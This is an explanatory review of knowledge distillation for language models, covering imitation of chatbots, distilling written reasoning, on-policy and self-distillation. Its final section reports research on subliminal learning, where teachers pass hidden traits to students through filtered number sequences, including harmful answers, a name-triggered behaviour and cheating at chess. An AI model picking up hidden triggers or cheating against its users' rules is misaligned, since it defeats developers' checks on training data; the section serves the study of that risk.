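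At two bytes per number, the teacher's probabilities for a million tokens of text would fill about 200 gigabytes, while the text itself takes up a few megabytes. Developers can save space by storing only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, or they can run the teacher during the student's training, which takes computing time. Matching the teacher's probabilities directly also requires both models to use the same vocabulary, and companies that sell access to a model often hide its probabilities.

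Training on the teacher's text avoids these problems. The teacher generates text slowly, one token at a time, but any number of students can then be trained on it, whatever their vocabulary. Anyone who can use a chatbot can also collect its answers, with or without the owner's permission.

### Early copies of chatbots

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) showed in *Alpaca* that training a small model on a large model's answers could be cheap. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on these examples in three hours for less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the resulting model, also called Alpaca, with text-davinci-003 on tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which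 model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974. An evaluation based mostly on writing tasks might not penalise such errors.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this weakness systematically in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They collected ChatGPT conversations from public sources, mainly a website where users share them, and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and judged around 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The prompts excluded programming, which the raters could not reliably assess.

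On automatic tests of knowledge, programming and factual recall, however, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and training on more ChatGPT conversations did not help. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT data | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
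| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Some of these changes probably come from the format of the answers rather than from knowledge. The test counts only exact matches, so training on long conversational replies can lower the score of a model that knows the answer. 6,000 trivia questions are unlikely to contain many of the facts needed for other trivia questions, so training on them may mostly have taught the student to give short answers and use what it already knew.

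The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the student with the most ChatGPT data also gave a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the model without ChatGPT data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. According to GPT-4, 98% of that student's answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57% without ChatGPT data. In one example, the student's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but its content was completely wrong. Imitating style had some practical value, because students also picked up ChatGPT's habit of declining toxic requests.

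Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly affects how it uses that knowledge. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers may encourage the student to make up facts, because when the answers contain facts it never learned, it is trained to make confident statements about things it does not know. Larger starting models improved the results much more than additional ChatGPT data, and they advised developers of open models to work on better pre-training.

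### Copying written reasoning

Within two years, imitation was producing much stronger results with a different kind of text, the long working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such a model, trained largely through reinforcement learning, and several smaller models distilled from it.

In one training example, the problem is to find the only whole number n for which a certain minimum sum is also a whole number. The response starts with a geometric approach, then switches to calculus and gets a minimum of √(n⁴ + 289). After a comment that this seems too simple, it goes back over the steps and uses the factors of 289 to work out that n must be 12. It ends by substituting 12 into the formula, which gives 145, a whole number. A student model trained on this text has a target for every step, including the checks.

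DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples, averaging roughly 5,400 tokens, and fine-tuned six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights on them. This fine-tuning used only text, without the teacher's probabilities or reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, the smallest fine-tuned model got 28.9% of the answers right. GPT-4o, which does not write out such long reasoning, got 9.3%.

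DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, the 32-billion-weight model it had used for distillation. At 512 attempts per step, the model made over five million attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
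|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distillation gave better results on every test, including by 25.6 percentage points on AIME. These figures show that distillation is the better choice for a developer who already has a strong teacher, but they leave out the cost of training that teacher, a model with 671 billion weights and extensive reinforcement learning of its own. All the distilled models also scored below the teacher on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond existing models may still require larger models and more reinforcement learning.

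*DeepSeek-R1* did not include the 800,000 examples, so other researchers had to work out what makes such data effective. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most, they changed one step in preparing the data, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-weight model on them and compared its scores in mathematics, programming and science.

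Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of eight or sixteen. Having the teacher answer each question up to 16 times was a good way to get more data. None of the methods for removing wrong or poor answers helped significantly. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was a better teacher than the much larger DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the tests itself.

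The final dataset contained 1.2 million examples. OpenThinker3-7B, the model trained on it, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, which the team had kept out of its experiments. The team's previous version, trained on about a million examples, had scored 38.7%, so most of the improvement probably came from better choices rather than the extra data. DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model scored 38.0%.

OpenThinker3-7B also led DeepSeek's model by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond in tests by Guha and colleagues. They measured 33.2% for DeepSeek's model, but DeepSeek had reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to less than five points. Differences in how the two groups ran the test may explain the difference between the two scores.

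### Why reasoning transferred better than facts

Part of the explanation is that methods apply more widely than facts. A model that learns to check a solution by putting it back into the equation can do this for any equation, while learning that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania doesn't help it name the capital of Myanmar. A few hundred thousand worked solutions can therefore repeat a useful method many thousands of times, whereas the same number of chatbot answers covers only a small fraction of the facts people ask about.

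Guha and colleagues' result on wrong answers fits this explanation. If students mainly memorised answers, removing the wrong ones from the training data should help. A solution with a mistake near the end can still demonstrate a good method. But the teachers may have made too few mistakes for the filtering to matter.

DeepSeek also used more text and better starting models in 2025 than Gudibande and colleagues did in 2023. Its examples came to over 4 billion tokens, nearly thirty times as many. Gudibande and colleagues had found that the starting model matters more than the amount of imitation data, and DeepSeek's results are consistent with that. With the same 800,000 examples, AIME scores rose from 28.9% for the student with 1.5 billion weights to 55.5% at 7 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. No experiment has separated the effects of the type of text, the amount of text and the starting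 model.

Evaluation methods also changed. In 2023, much of the optimism rested on people's impressions of answers, which a confident style can improve. Mathematics contest problems have known answers, so style does not affect the score.

The 2023 finding about facts therefore still largely holds. The student models trained to reason improved on problems they could solve by working through them, but the tests provide little evidence about whether they learned new facts. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, none of the nine models in Guha and colleagues' comparison scored above 12.7%, and OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%.

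### When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

QwQ-32B was a better teacher than a stronger model, possibly because the two models write out their reasoning differently. Researchers have also long observed a more general effect, called the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher eventually makes the student worse.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the gap in a large set of experiments at Apple. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from soft targets alone, at a temperature of 1. That temperature gave the best results, as Kim and Rush had found for translation. Next-token predictions are usually much less certain than a digit classifier's, so they probably need no further softening.

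As the teachers improved, the KL divergence between teacher and student grew, meaning that better teachers were harder to copy. At first the teacher's better predictions more than made up for this, but beyond a certain point the student's loss on ordinary text began to rise. The gap between teacher and student depended on how well the two models could learn, not only on their sizes. A small teacher with a lot of training could be as hard to copy as a larger one with less.

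Busbridge and colleagues summarised the results in a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%. In words:

student's loss = teacher's loss + (difficulty of copying the teacher) × (limits of the student)

In full:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss on ordinary text, and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of weights in the student, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach after ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from the experiments. The formula has no separate terms for the teacher's size and training length because they affected the student only through L_T.

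The last bracket represents the student's limits and shrinks as the student gets more weights or more training tokens. The part between L_T and that bracket represents the difficulty of copying the teacher and grows as the teacher's loss falls. A better teacher therefore lowers L_T but raises the rest of the sum. The best teacher for a given student balances these two effects, and a larger or longer-trained student can benefit from a better teacher.

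Everything after L_T in the formula is positive, so it always predicts that a student will do worse than its teacher. In some of the experiments the student did better, much as Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they copied, so the formula is only an approximation in those cases.

### When distillation saves computing

Training on soft targets takes extra computation, because the teacher has to process every token that the student trains on. A common rough estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, and producing a prediction takes two. A student with 1 billion weights then needs 6 billion operations per token, and a teacher with 8 billion weights adds 16 billion. With the same amount of computation, the student could train on nearly four times as much ordinary text without a teacher.

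Busbridge and colleagues used their formula to compare distillation with ordinary training at equal compute. If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. With a large enough budget, ordinary training always catches up. Given enough text, it can find the best predictions that a model of that size can make. A distilled student can match those predictions only if its teacher is ideally chosen.

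If the developer also has to train the teacher, and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is better at every compute budget. Busbridge and colleagues remark that if this were not so, training through a second model would beat training directly on the goal. Distillation can still be worthwhile when the same teacher can train several students, or when the teacher is a product in its own right, as is often the case at large AI companies that sell a large model along with smaller ones.

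When the compute budget has to cover both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. Beyond that size, training the teacher for longer improves it with less compute than making it larger.

These results cover pre-training on web text and predict loss, so they may not apply to students that learn from written reasoning. Ordinary web text contains few long solutions that show the checks and false starts, and DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning, not with more pre-training. The loss that the formula predicts is also not a reliable guide to how useful a model will be, since Kim and Rush's student translated better while its loss got worse.

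By 2026, many developers were using teachers no larger than the student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes this practice at several companies, including DeepSeek and the chip maker NVIDIA. These companies make copies of one model, use reinforcement learning to turn each copy into a specialist in an area such as mathematics or programming, and then distil all the specialists into a single student. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. They do this mainly because training one model on each subject in turn tends to erode the skills it learned earlier. A specialist that started as a copy of the same model is probably easier for the student to imitate than a much larger teacher.

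These systems also differ from Alpaca and the R1 students in that they train on-policy, meaning that the student generates the training text and the teachers score each token.

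## Teachers that grade the student's own writing

A student trained only on its teacher's text gets little practice continuing from its own mistakes, which add up in a long answer.

If a student makes one slip per 1,000 tokens on average, the chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no slips is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 5,400 tokens, the average length of DeepSeek's reasoning examples, the chance is below half a percent. Many slips do no harm, and a student that has learned to check its work will catch some of the others. But a slip can make the next one more likely, because it puts the student in a position that its training text never covered.

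Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied this problem in programs that learn to act by copying an expert. Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step in the situations the expert encounters. An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell shows that it can make as many as T²ε errors over T steps on its own. The bound grows with the square of T because in a longer task the learner has more chances to leave the expert's path and more steps to get wrong afterwards. If each step is a token, then in the worst case every token after the first slip is also wrong. At one slip per 1,000 tokens, a 100-token answer would then contain about 5 wrong tokens on average, and a 1,000-token answer about 370.

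Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act and then asks the expert for the right action in every situation the learner got into. It adds these examples to the training data, retrains the learner on all the data, and repeats. The number of errors then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

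### A score for every token

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, at each position, the probability that it would have given to the token the student chose.
3. The training program compares this with the student's own probability for the token.
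4. The update makes the token more likely if the teacher's probability was higher, and less likely if the student's was.

The usual comparison is

signal for token t = log p_teacher(token t) − log p_student(token t)

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and on what the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the signal is +1.4. The teacher can score a whole answer in one pass, which is much faster than writing an answer.

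*On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, includes a student's scored answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable after that reasoning. The example shows that the signal measures how far the student departs from what the teacher would write next, not whether the answer is right.

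Two papers from June 2023 introduced versions of this method. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presented Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which lets the developer choose how much of the training text comes from the student and how to measure the student's distance from the teacher. The researchers distilled a teacher with about 3 billion weights into students with 77 million to 800 million. On summarisation, training on the students' own text improved them 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did. The figure was 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for school maths. *MiniLLM* (2023) compared whole answers, so that training also took account of how each token affects the ones after it. Thinking Machines left this out because it did not improve results.

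In reinforcement learning the student also writes the text, but a grade of right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. Distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because it also used shorter answers and smaller batches, distillation needed 50 to 100 times less computation. It had an easier task, however, because the student only had to copy strategies that reinforcement learning had already found by trial and error.

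With this signal, a developer can also reuse prompts, whereas repeating one problem in reinforcement learning often teaches a model to memorise the final answer. In another experiment, the student wrote 5,120 answers to a single calculus problem, and training on the teacher's scores for them brought it close to the teacher's level on AIME 2024.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Training on soft targets minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), while the signal above minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). Both are zero when the student matches its teacher perfectly, but a small student can usually only approximate its teacher, and the best approximation depends on which divergence is minimised.

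Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem by algebra half the time and by geometry the other half, and almost never produces a confused mixture. A small student cannot reproduce this pattern and has two ways of approximating it:

| | Algebra | Confused mixture | Geometry | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | | |
| Student that spreads its probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
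| Student that picks one method | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that neglects geometry. It is lower for the student that spreads its probability, even though a third of that student's answers are confused. Reverse KL weights each option by the student's probability, so it penalises text that the teacher would be unlikely to write and is lower for the student that always uses algebra. *MiniLLM* used reverse KL because forward KL can push a small model to produce poor text that its teacher would never write.

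Agarwal and colleagues found that the students' outputs became less diverse as they moved from forward to reverse KL, and that the best divergence depended on the task. They also showed that the choice of divergence is separate from the source of the text, since several of their best results came from applying forward KL to the student's own writing. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) reports that recent methods increasingly use reverse KL because it performs better, but that reverse KL can be low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on less likely tokens.

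### Accuracy and cost

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same model with 8 billion weights, which had already trained on a teacher's text. Figures in brackets are the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
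|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text only | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) | 42.0% | |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results in a tenth of the computing time, though the 1,800 hours do not include training the teacher. The Qwen team took the figures in brackets to suggest that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so these increases amount to one more problem per contest.

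A test with many more attempts had the opposite result. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distilled a 4-billion-weight teacher into a 1.7-billion-weight student. The student's accuracy on a single attempt at AIME 2024 rose from 4.2% to 12.0%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the original student solved 70.0% of the problems at least once, and the distilled one only 53.3%. The original student overtook the distilled one at about 64 attempts. This fits the example with algebra and geometry, which suggests that the distilled student uses good methods more often and rare ones less. The Qwen3 student had a different teacher and had already learned from a teacher's text, which may explain why it did not lose variety in the same way.

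Thinking Machines repeated the Qwen experiment on a smaller scale. It first trained a model with 8 billion weights on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, raised this to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more of the teacher's text would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the teacher also had to write the text. The estimate extends a trend well beyond the data, so the ratios are approximate. The teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, which is the same size as the student and worked slightly better than a model with 32 billion weights.

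### Merging specialists and restoring lost skills

Companies that distil several specialists into one student use the same kind of scoring. The specialist in each prompt's subject scores the student's answer. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) give the student's scores before and after this stage.

| Model and test | Student before | Student after | Best teacher |
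|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 67.8 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, BrowseComp (research on the web) | 42.5 | 45.4 | 51.7 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, creative writing | 90.1 | 86.2 | 90.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Terminal Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
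| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

In several cases the student matched or beat its specialist. NVIDIA suggests that some of the improvement on command-line tasks came from the office-work teacher, because the student did especially well on data science tasks. MiMo-V2-Flash had no specialist for creative writing, so an unchanged copy of the student served as the best available teacher, and the creative writing score still fell.

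The weak results involve teachers that had learned by imitating examples. The best BrowseComp teacher for MiMo-V2-Flash was trained this way, whereas the mathematics and programming teachers had improved through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. NVIDIA's teacher for general reasoning had trained on a large collection of solutions written by another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a teacher's advantage comes from text that the student has never seen, the student will seldom write anything that lets the teacher pass on that advantage.

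NVIDIA partly remedied this with a short warm-up, in which the student trained on some of the teacher's data before the scoring began. On BrowseComp, the final score was 44.4 with the warm-up and 33.0 without it. On GDPval, a test of professional office work, the scores were 46.7 and 35.3. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam. NVIDIA concluded that the warm-up can bring the student's way of working closer to the teacher's, but is too brief to replace the teacher's much longer training in reasoning.

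*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the most complete switch to this method. DeepSeek entirely replaced its stage of reinforcement learning on mixed subjects with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist models. It also compared the student's and teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the token the student chose gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. NVIDIA also tried comparing probabilities across the whole vocabulary, but got worse results on some tests, including Terminal Bench. It suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities becomes unreliable after text that the teacher would never have written. The two companies trained different models in different ways, so both findings may be right.

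Too much distillation can also undo the gains it produced. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reports that some test scores peaked within a few steps and then declined. In a second stage of training, NVIDIA limited the penalty for any one token to about −0.22, because the ordinary signal has no lower limit when the teacher assigns a token a probability near zero.

If later training damages some of a model's skills, an earlier copy of the model can serve as a teacher too. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal company documents and general conversations. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The company then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the newly trained model, using general prompts unrelated to the documents. The instruction score recovered to 83%, and the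 document score rose further, to 41%.

*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Z.ai, applies this to a much larger model. Z.ai trained it with reinforcement learning in several stages, and the later stages weakened skills learned in the earlier ones. In a final stage, copies of the model saved at the end of the earlier stages served as teachers, scoring its answers to prompts from those stages. One answer per prompt was enough because the teacher's probabilities replaced the average reward as the baseline.

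### The same model as its own teacher

A model can teach itself, without an older copy or a specialist, if the teacher's prompt contains something that the student's prompt lacks. The student gets only a question and writes an answer. The same model then scores that answer with extra material in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those the model produces with the extra material. Researchers call this material privileged information because the student will not have it once deployed.

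Song and Zheng describe three methods of this kind. The teacher is given a solution in OPSD, a demonstration in SDFT, and feedback on the student's attempt in SDPO. According to Hugging Face, Cursor, the maker of a code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model in a similar way. Cursor inserted a hint describing the behaviour it wanted, and trained the model to behave without the hint as it did with the hint.

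Self-distillation can work without a stronger model because following a solution is easier than finding one. Suppose a model gives the right next step in a proof a probability of 0.1 when it sees only the question, and 0.7 when it also sees the solution. If the student writes that step, the signal is log 7, or about +1.9, even though the same weights produce both probabilities. The new information comes from whoever wrote the solution or hint, or from the test that produced the feedback. Self-distillation can therefore store in the weights some of the improvement that feedback would otherwise bring only within one conversation.

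*ReTeach* (2026) has the model produce much of the privileged information itself, by reflecting on its first answer and trying again. This text goes into the teacher's prompt. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so the teacher improves without abrupt changes. Training counts each example more or less depending on whether the first answer and the retry were right.

Models that already write long reasoning have benefited less. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that self-distillation made five such models worse on long reasoning. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-weight model averaged 34.0% on four sets of contest problems before training. Its average rose to 38.1% when the model wrote 256 tokens per answer in training, but fell to 32.7% when it wrote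 2,048. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. Self-distillation may do harm because a teacher that can see the solution favours a direct route, while a student that can't see it needs to explore and check.

### When a good teacher fails

Separate teachers can also fail, even when they score higher than the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) concluded that a teacher succeeds only if its way of reasoning is compatible with the student's and it offers something the student has not already learned.

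To test compatibility, the researchers trained the same student separately with two teachers that had broadly similar scores. The student was a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had only been pre-trained. One teacher had gone straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, while the other was a finished chatbot. The student learned more from the first teacher, whose most likely next tokens matched the student's more often at the start of training. The student's agreement with the chatbot eventually reached the same level, but its accuracy remained lower than with the first teacher.

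*MOPD* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A student scored 51.5% on AIME 2025 when its teacher was a mathematics specialist, but 45.6% when the teacher was a stronger model whose predictions differed more from the student's. When the training compared several likely tokens at each position, the student with the stronger teacher scored 0.9%.

Li and colleagues tested whether a teacher must offer the student something new, using the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student, which had 1.5 billion parameters, did not improve at all when its teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. When the teacher was instead a copy of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them, even though this teacher scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter model.

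They then reversed the experiment, using the copy trained with reinforcement learning as the student. When its own earlier version was the teacher, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. It fell to the same level when the 7-billion-weight sibling was the teacher, although the sibling scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. The two teachers apparently made almost the same predictions about the student's text. On-policy distillation trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, and a teacher's higher test score does not guarantee that this will help the student.

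It is less clear why a capable teacher's signal has no effect. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) again found the strongest teacher to be the least effective, and found that success depends on whether the teacher gives higher probabilities to the tokens in right answers than to those in wrong ones. But in Li and colleagues' experiment, the unsuccessful 7-billion-weight teacher separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the successful teacher did. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that its corrections at different positions partly cancelled out. Their distillation was considerably more successful when they first trained the student on 200,000 answers from the chatbot teacher. Training on some of the teacher's text first also helped at NVIDIA.

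New facts are especially hard to teach this way. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested a student on chains of lookups in tables of four-digit numbers. After training with reverse KL, the student followed the procedure perfectly but got most of the entries wrong, such as writing 0135 instead of 8135. After training with forward KL and the same teacher, it recalled the entries but worked through unfamiliar expressions in the wrong order. Training with reverse KL and a teacher that had mastered the order corrected this.

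Much of the difficulty with teaching facts this way arises because the teacher grades only what the student writes. A student that gives the right number a probability of one in a million will almost never write it, so the teacher can almost never reward it. Penalising a wrong number helps little because, as Song and Zheng point out, the update raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. The right number therefore gets almost none of the increase.

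DAgger's guarantee requires that the expert be able to recover from the learner's mistakes, and this becomes a concern when answers are long. Li and colleagues took answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of the student's text, the teacher's continuation was right 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, its advantage was 2 points. Part of this decline is unavoidable, since less of the answer remains for the teacher to change. But training also became less stable as answers got longer. Answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens gave the best results. Training on answers of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens eventually broke down, starting at the ends of the answers and spreading towards the beginning.

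A task with many rounds of tool use can be longer still. For most such tasks, NVIDIA had the student write only one round at a time, partly because whole tasks varied widely in running time. NVIDIA has not established whether training on whole tasks would work better.

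## Traits that pass from teacher to student unnoticed

Developers use distillation to pass on abilities, but the student model can also pick up preferences and dispositions they didn't intend to teach, sometimes from text with no visible connection to those traits.

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest, without the instruction about owls. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers mentioned the teacher's favourite animal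 or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Training on numbers alone therefore does not explain the change.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning. In a more worrying version, the teacher tended to give harmful answers, and its student gave them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

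### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a result about teachers and students that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights have since changed by a small amount d. On some input, J records how much each of the model's outputs changes with each weight, so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

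student's change ≈ η Jᵀ J d

To see whether this points towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

d · (η Jᵀ J d) = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. The input affects only J, so this holds for a list of numbers as well as for a question about owls. If the teacher's change came from a training step that strengthened its preference for owls, the student's step will either strengthen the student's preference for owls or leave it unchanged.

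*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats a small demonstration by Cloud's group. A network that classifies handwritten digits has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and a student with the same starting weights learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student can then classify digits without having seen one.

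The theorem covers a single small step and does not predict how far the student will move. It also does not strictly apply to the owl experiment, because an instruction changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the resulting numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

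The same direction affects the choice of numbers differently in different models, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them. For example, Cloud's group found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

### Disagreement about how easily it happens

Most experiments with open models train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights, and leave the original weights fixed. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can take. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the standard opening instruction used in training, but in 12.9% without it.

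Feng and colleagues showed that the first finding came partly from using the same learning rate, or step size, for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest rank worked best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference, so the effect does not depend on adapters. Repeating a small dataset many times was much less effective than adding new examples.

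However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the most transfer. When they instead chose the rates at which the student best predicted new number sequences, as a developer normally would, preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed on. The 87% figure is therefore closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

Affection for cats is also a simple trait, which a developer could produce with one sentence of instructions. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested harder traits, again with teachers and students built from the same model.

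| Trait | Filtered training data | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | 90,000 number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name |
| Trying to cheat in a chess game it cannot otherwise win | 100,000 number sequences | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

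Students cheated at chess in at most 7.3% of games when they learned from one unchanged teacher or from any of three teachers with random changes to their internal activity. This makes it unlikely that training on numbers had simply damaged the model's good behaviour. The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities. When students learned from written numbers alone, the French rule took 4.5 million sequences to pass on and reached 17.0% at best.

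The letter-counting result only partly fits the idea of a single direction. The best direction Dubiński and colleagues found raised accuracy to only 48.8%, and it failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, while the student still got some of those right.

### Transfer between model families

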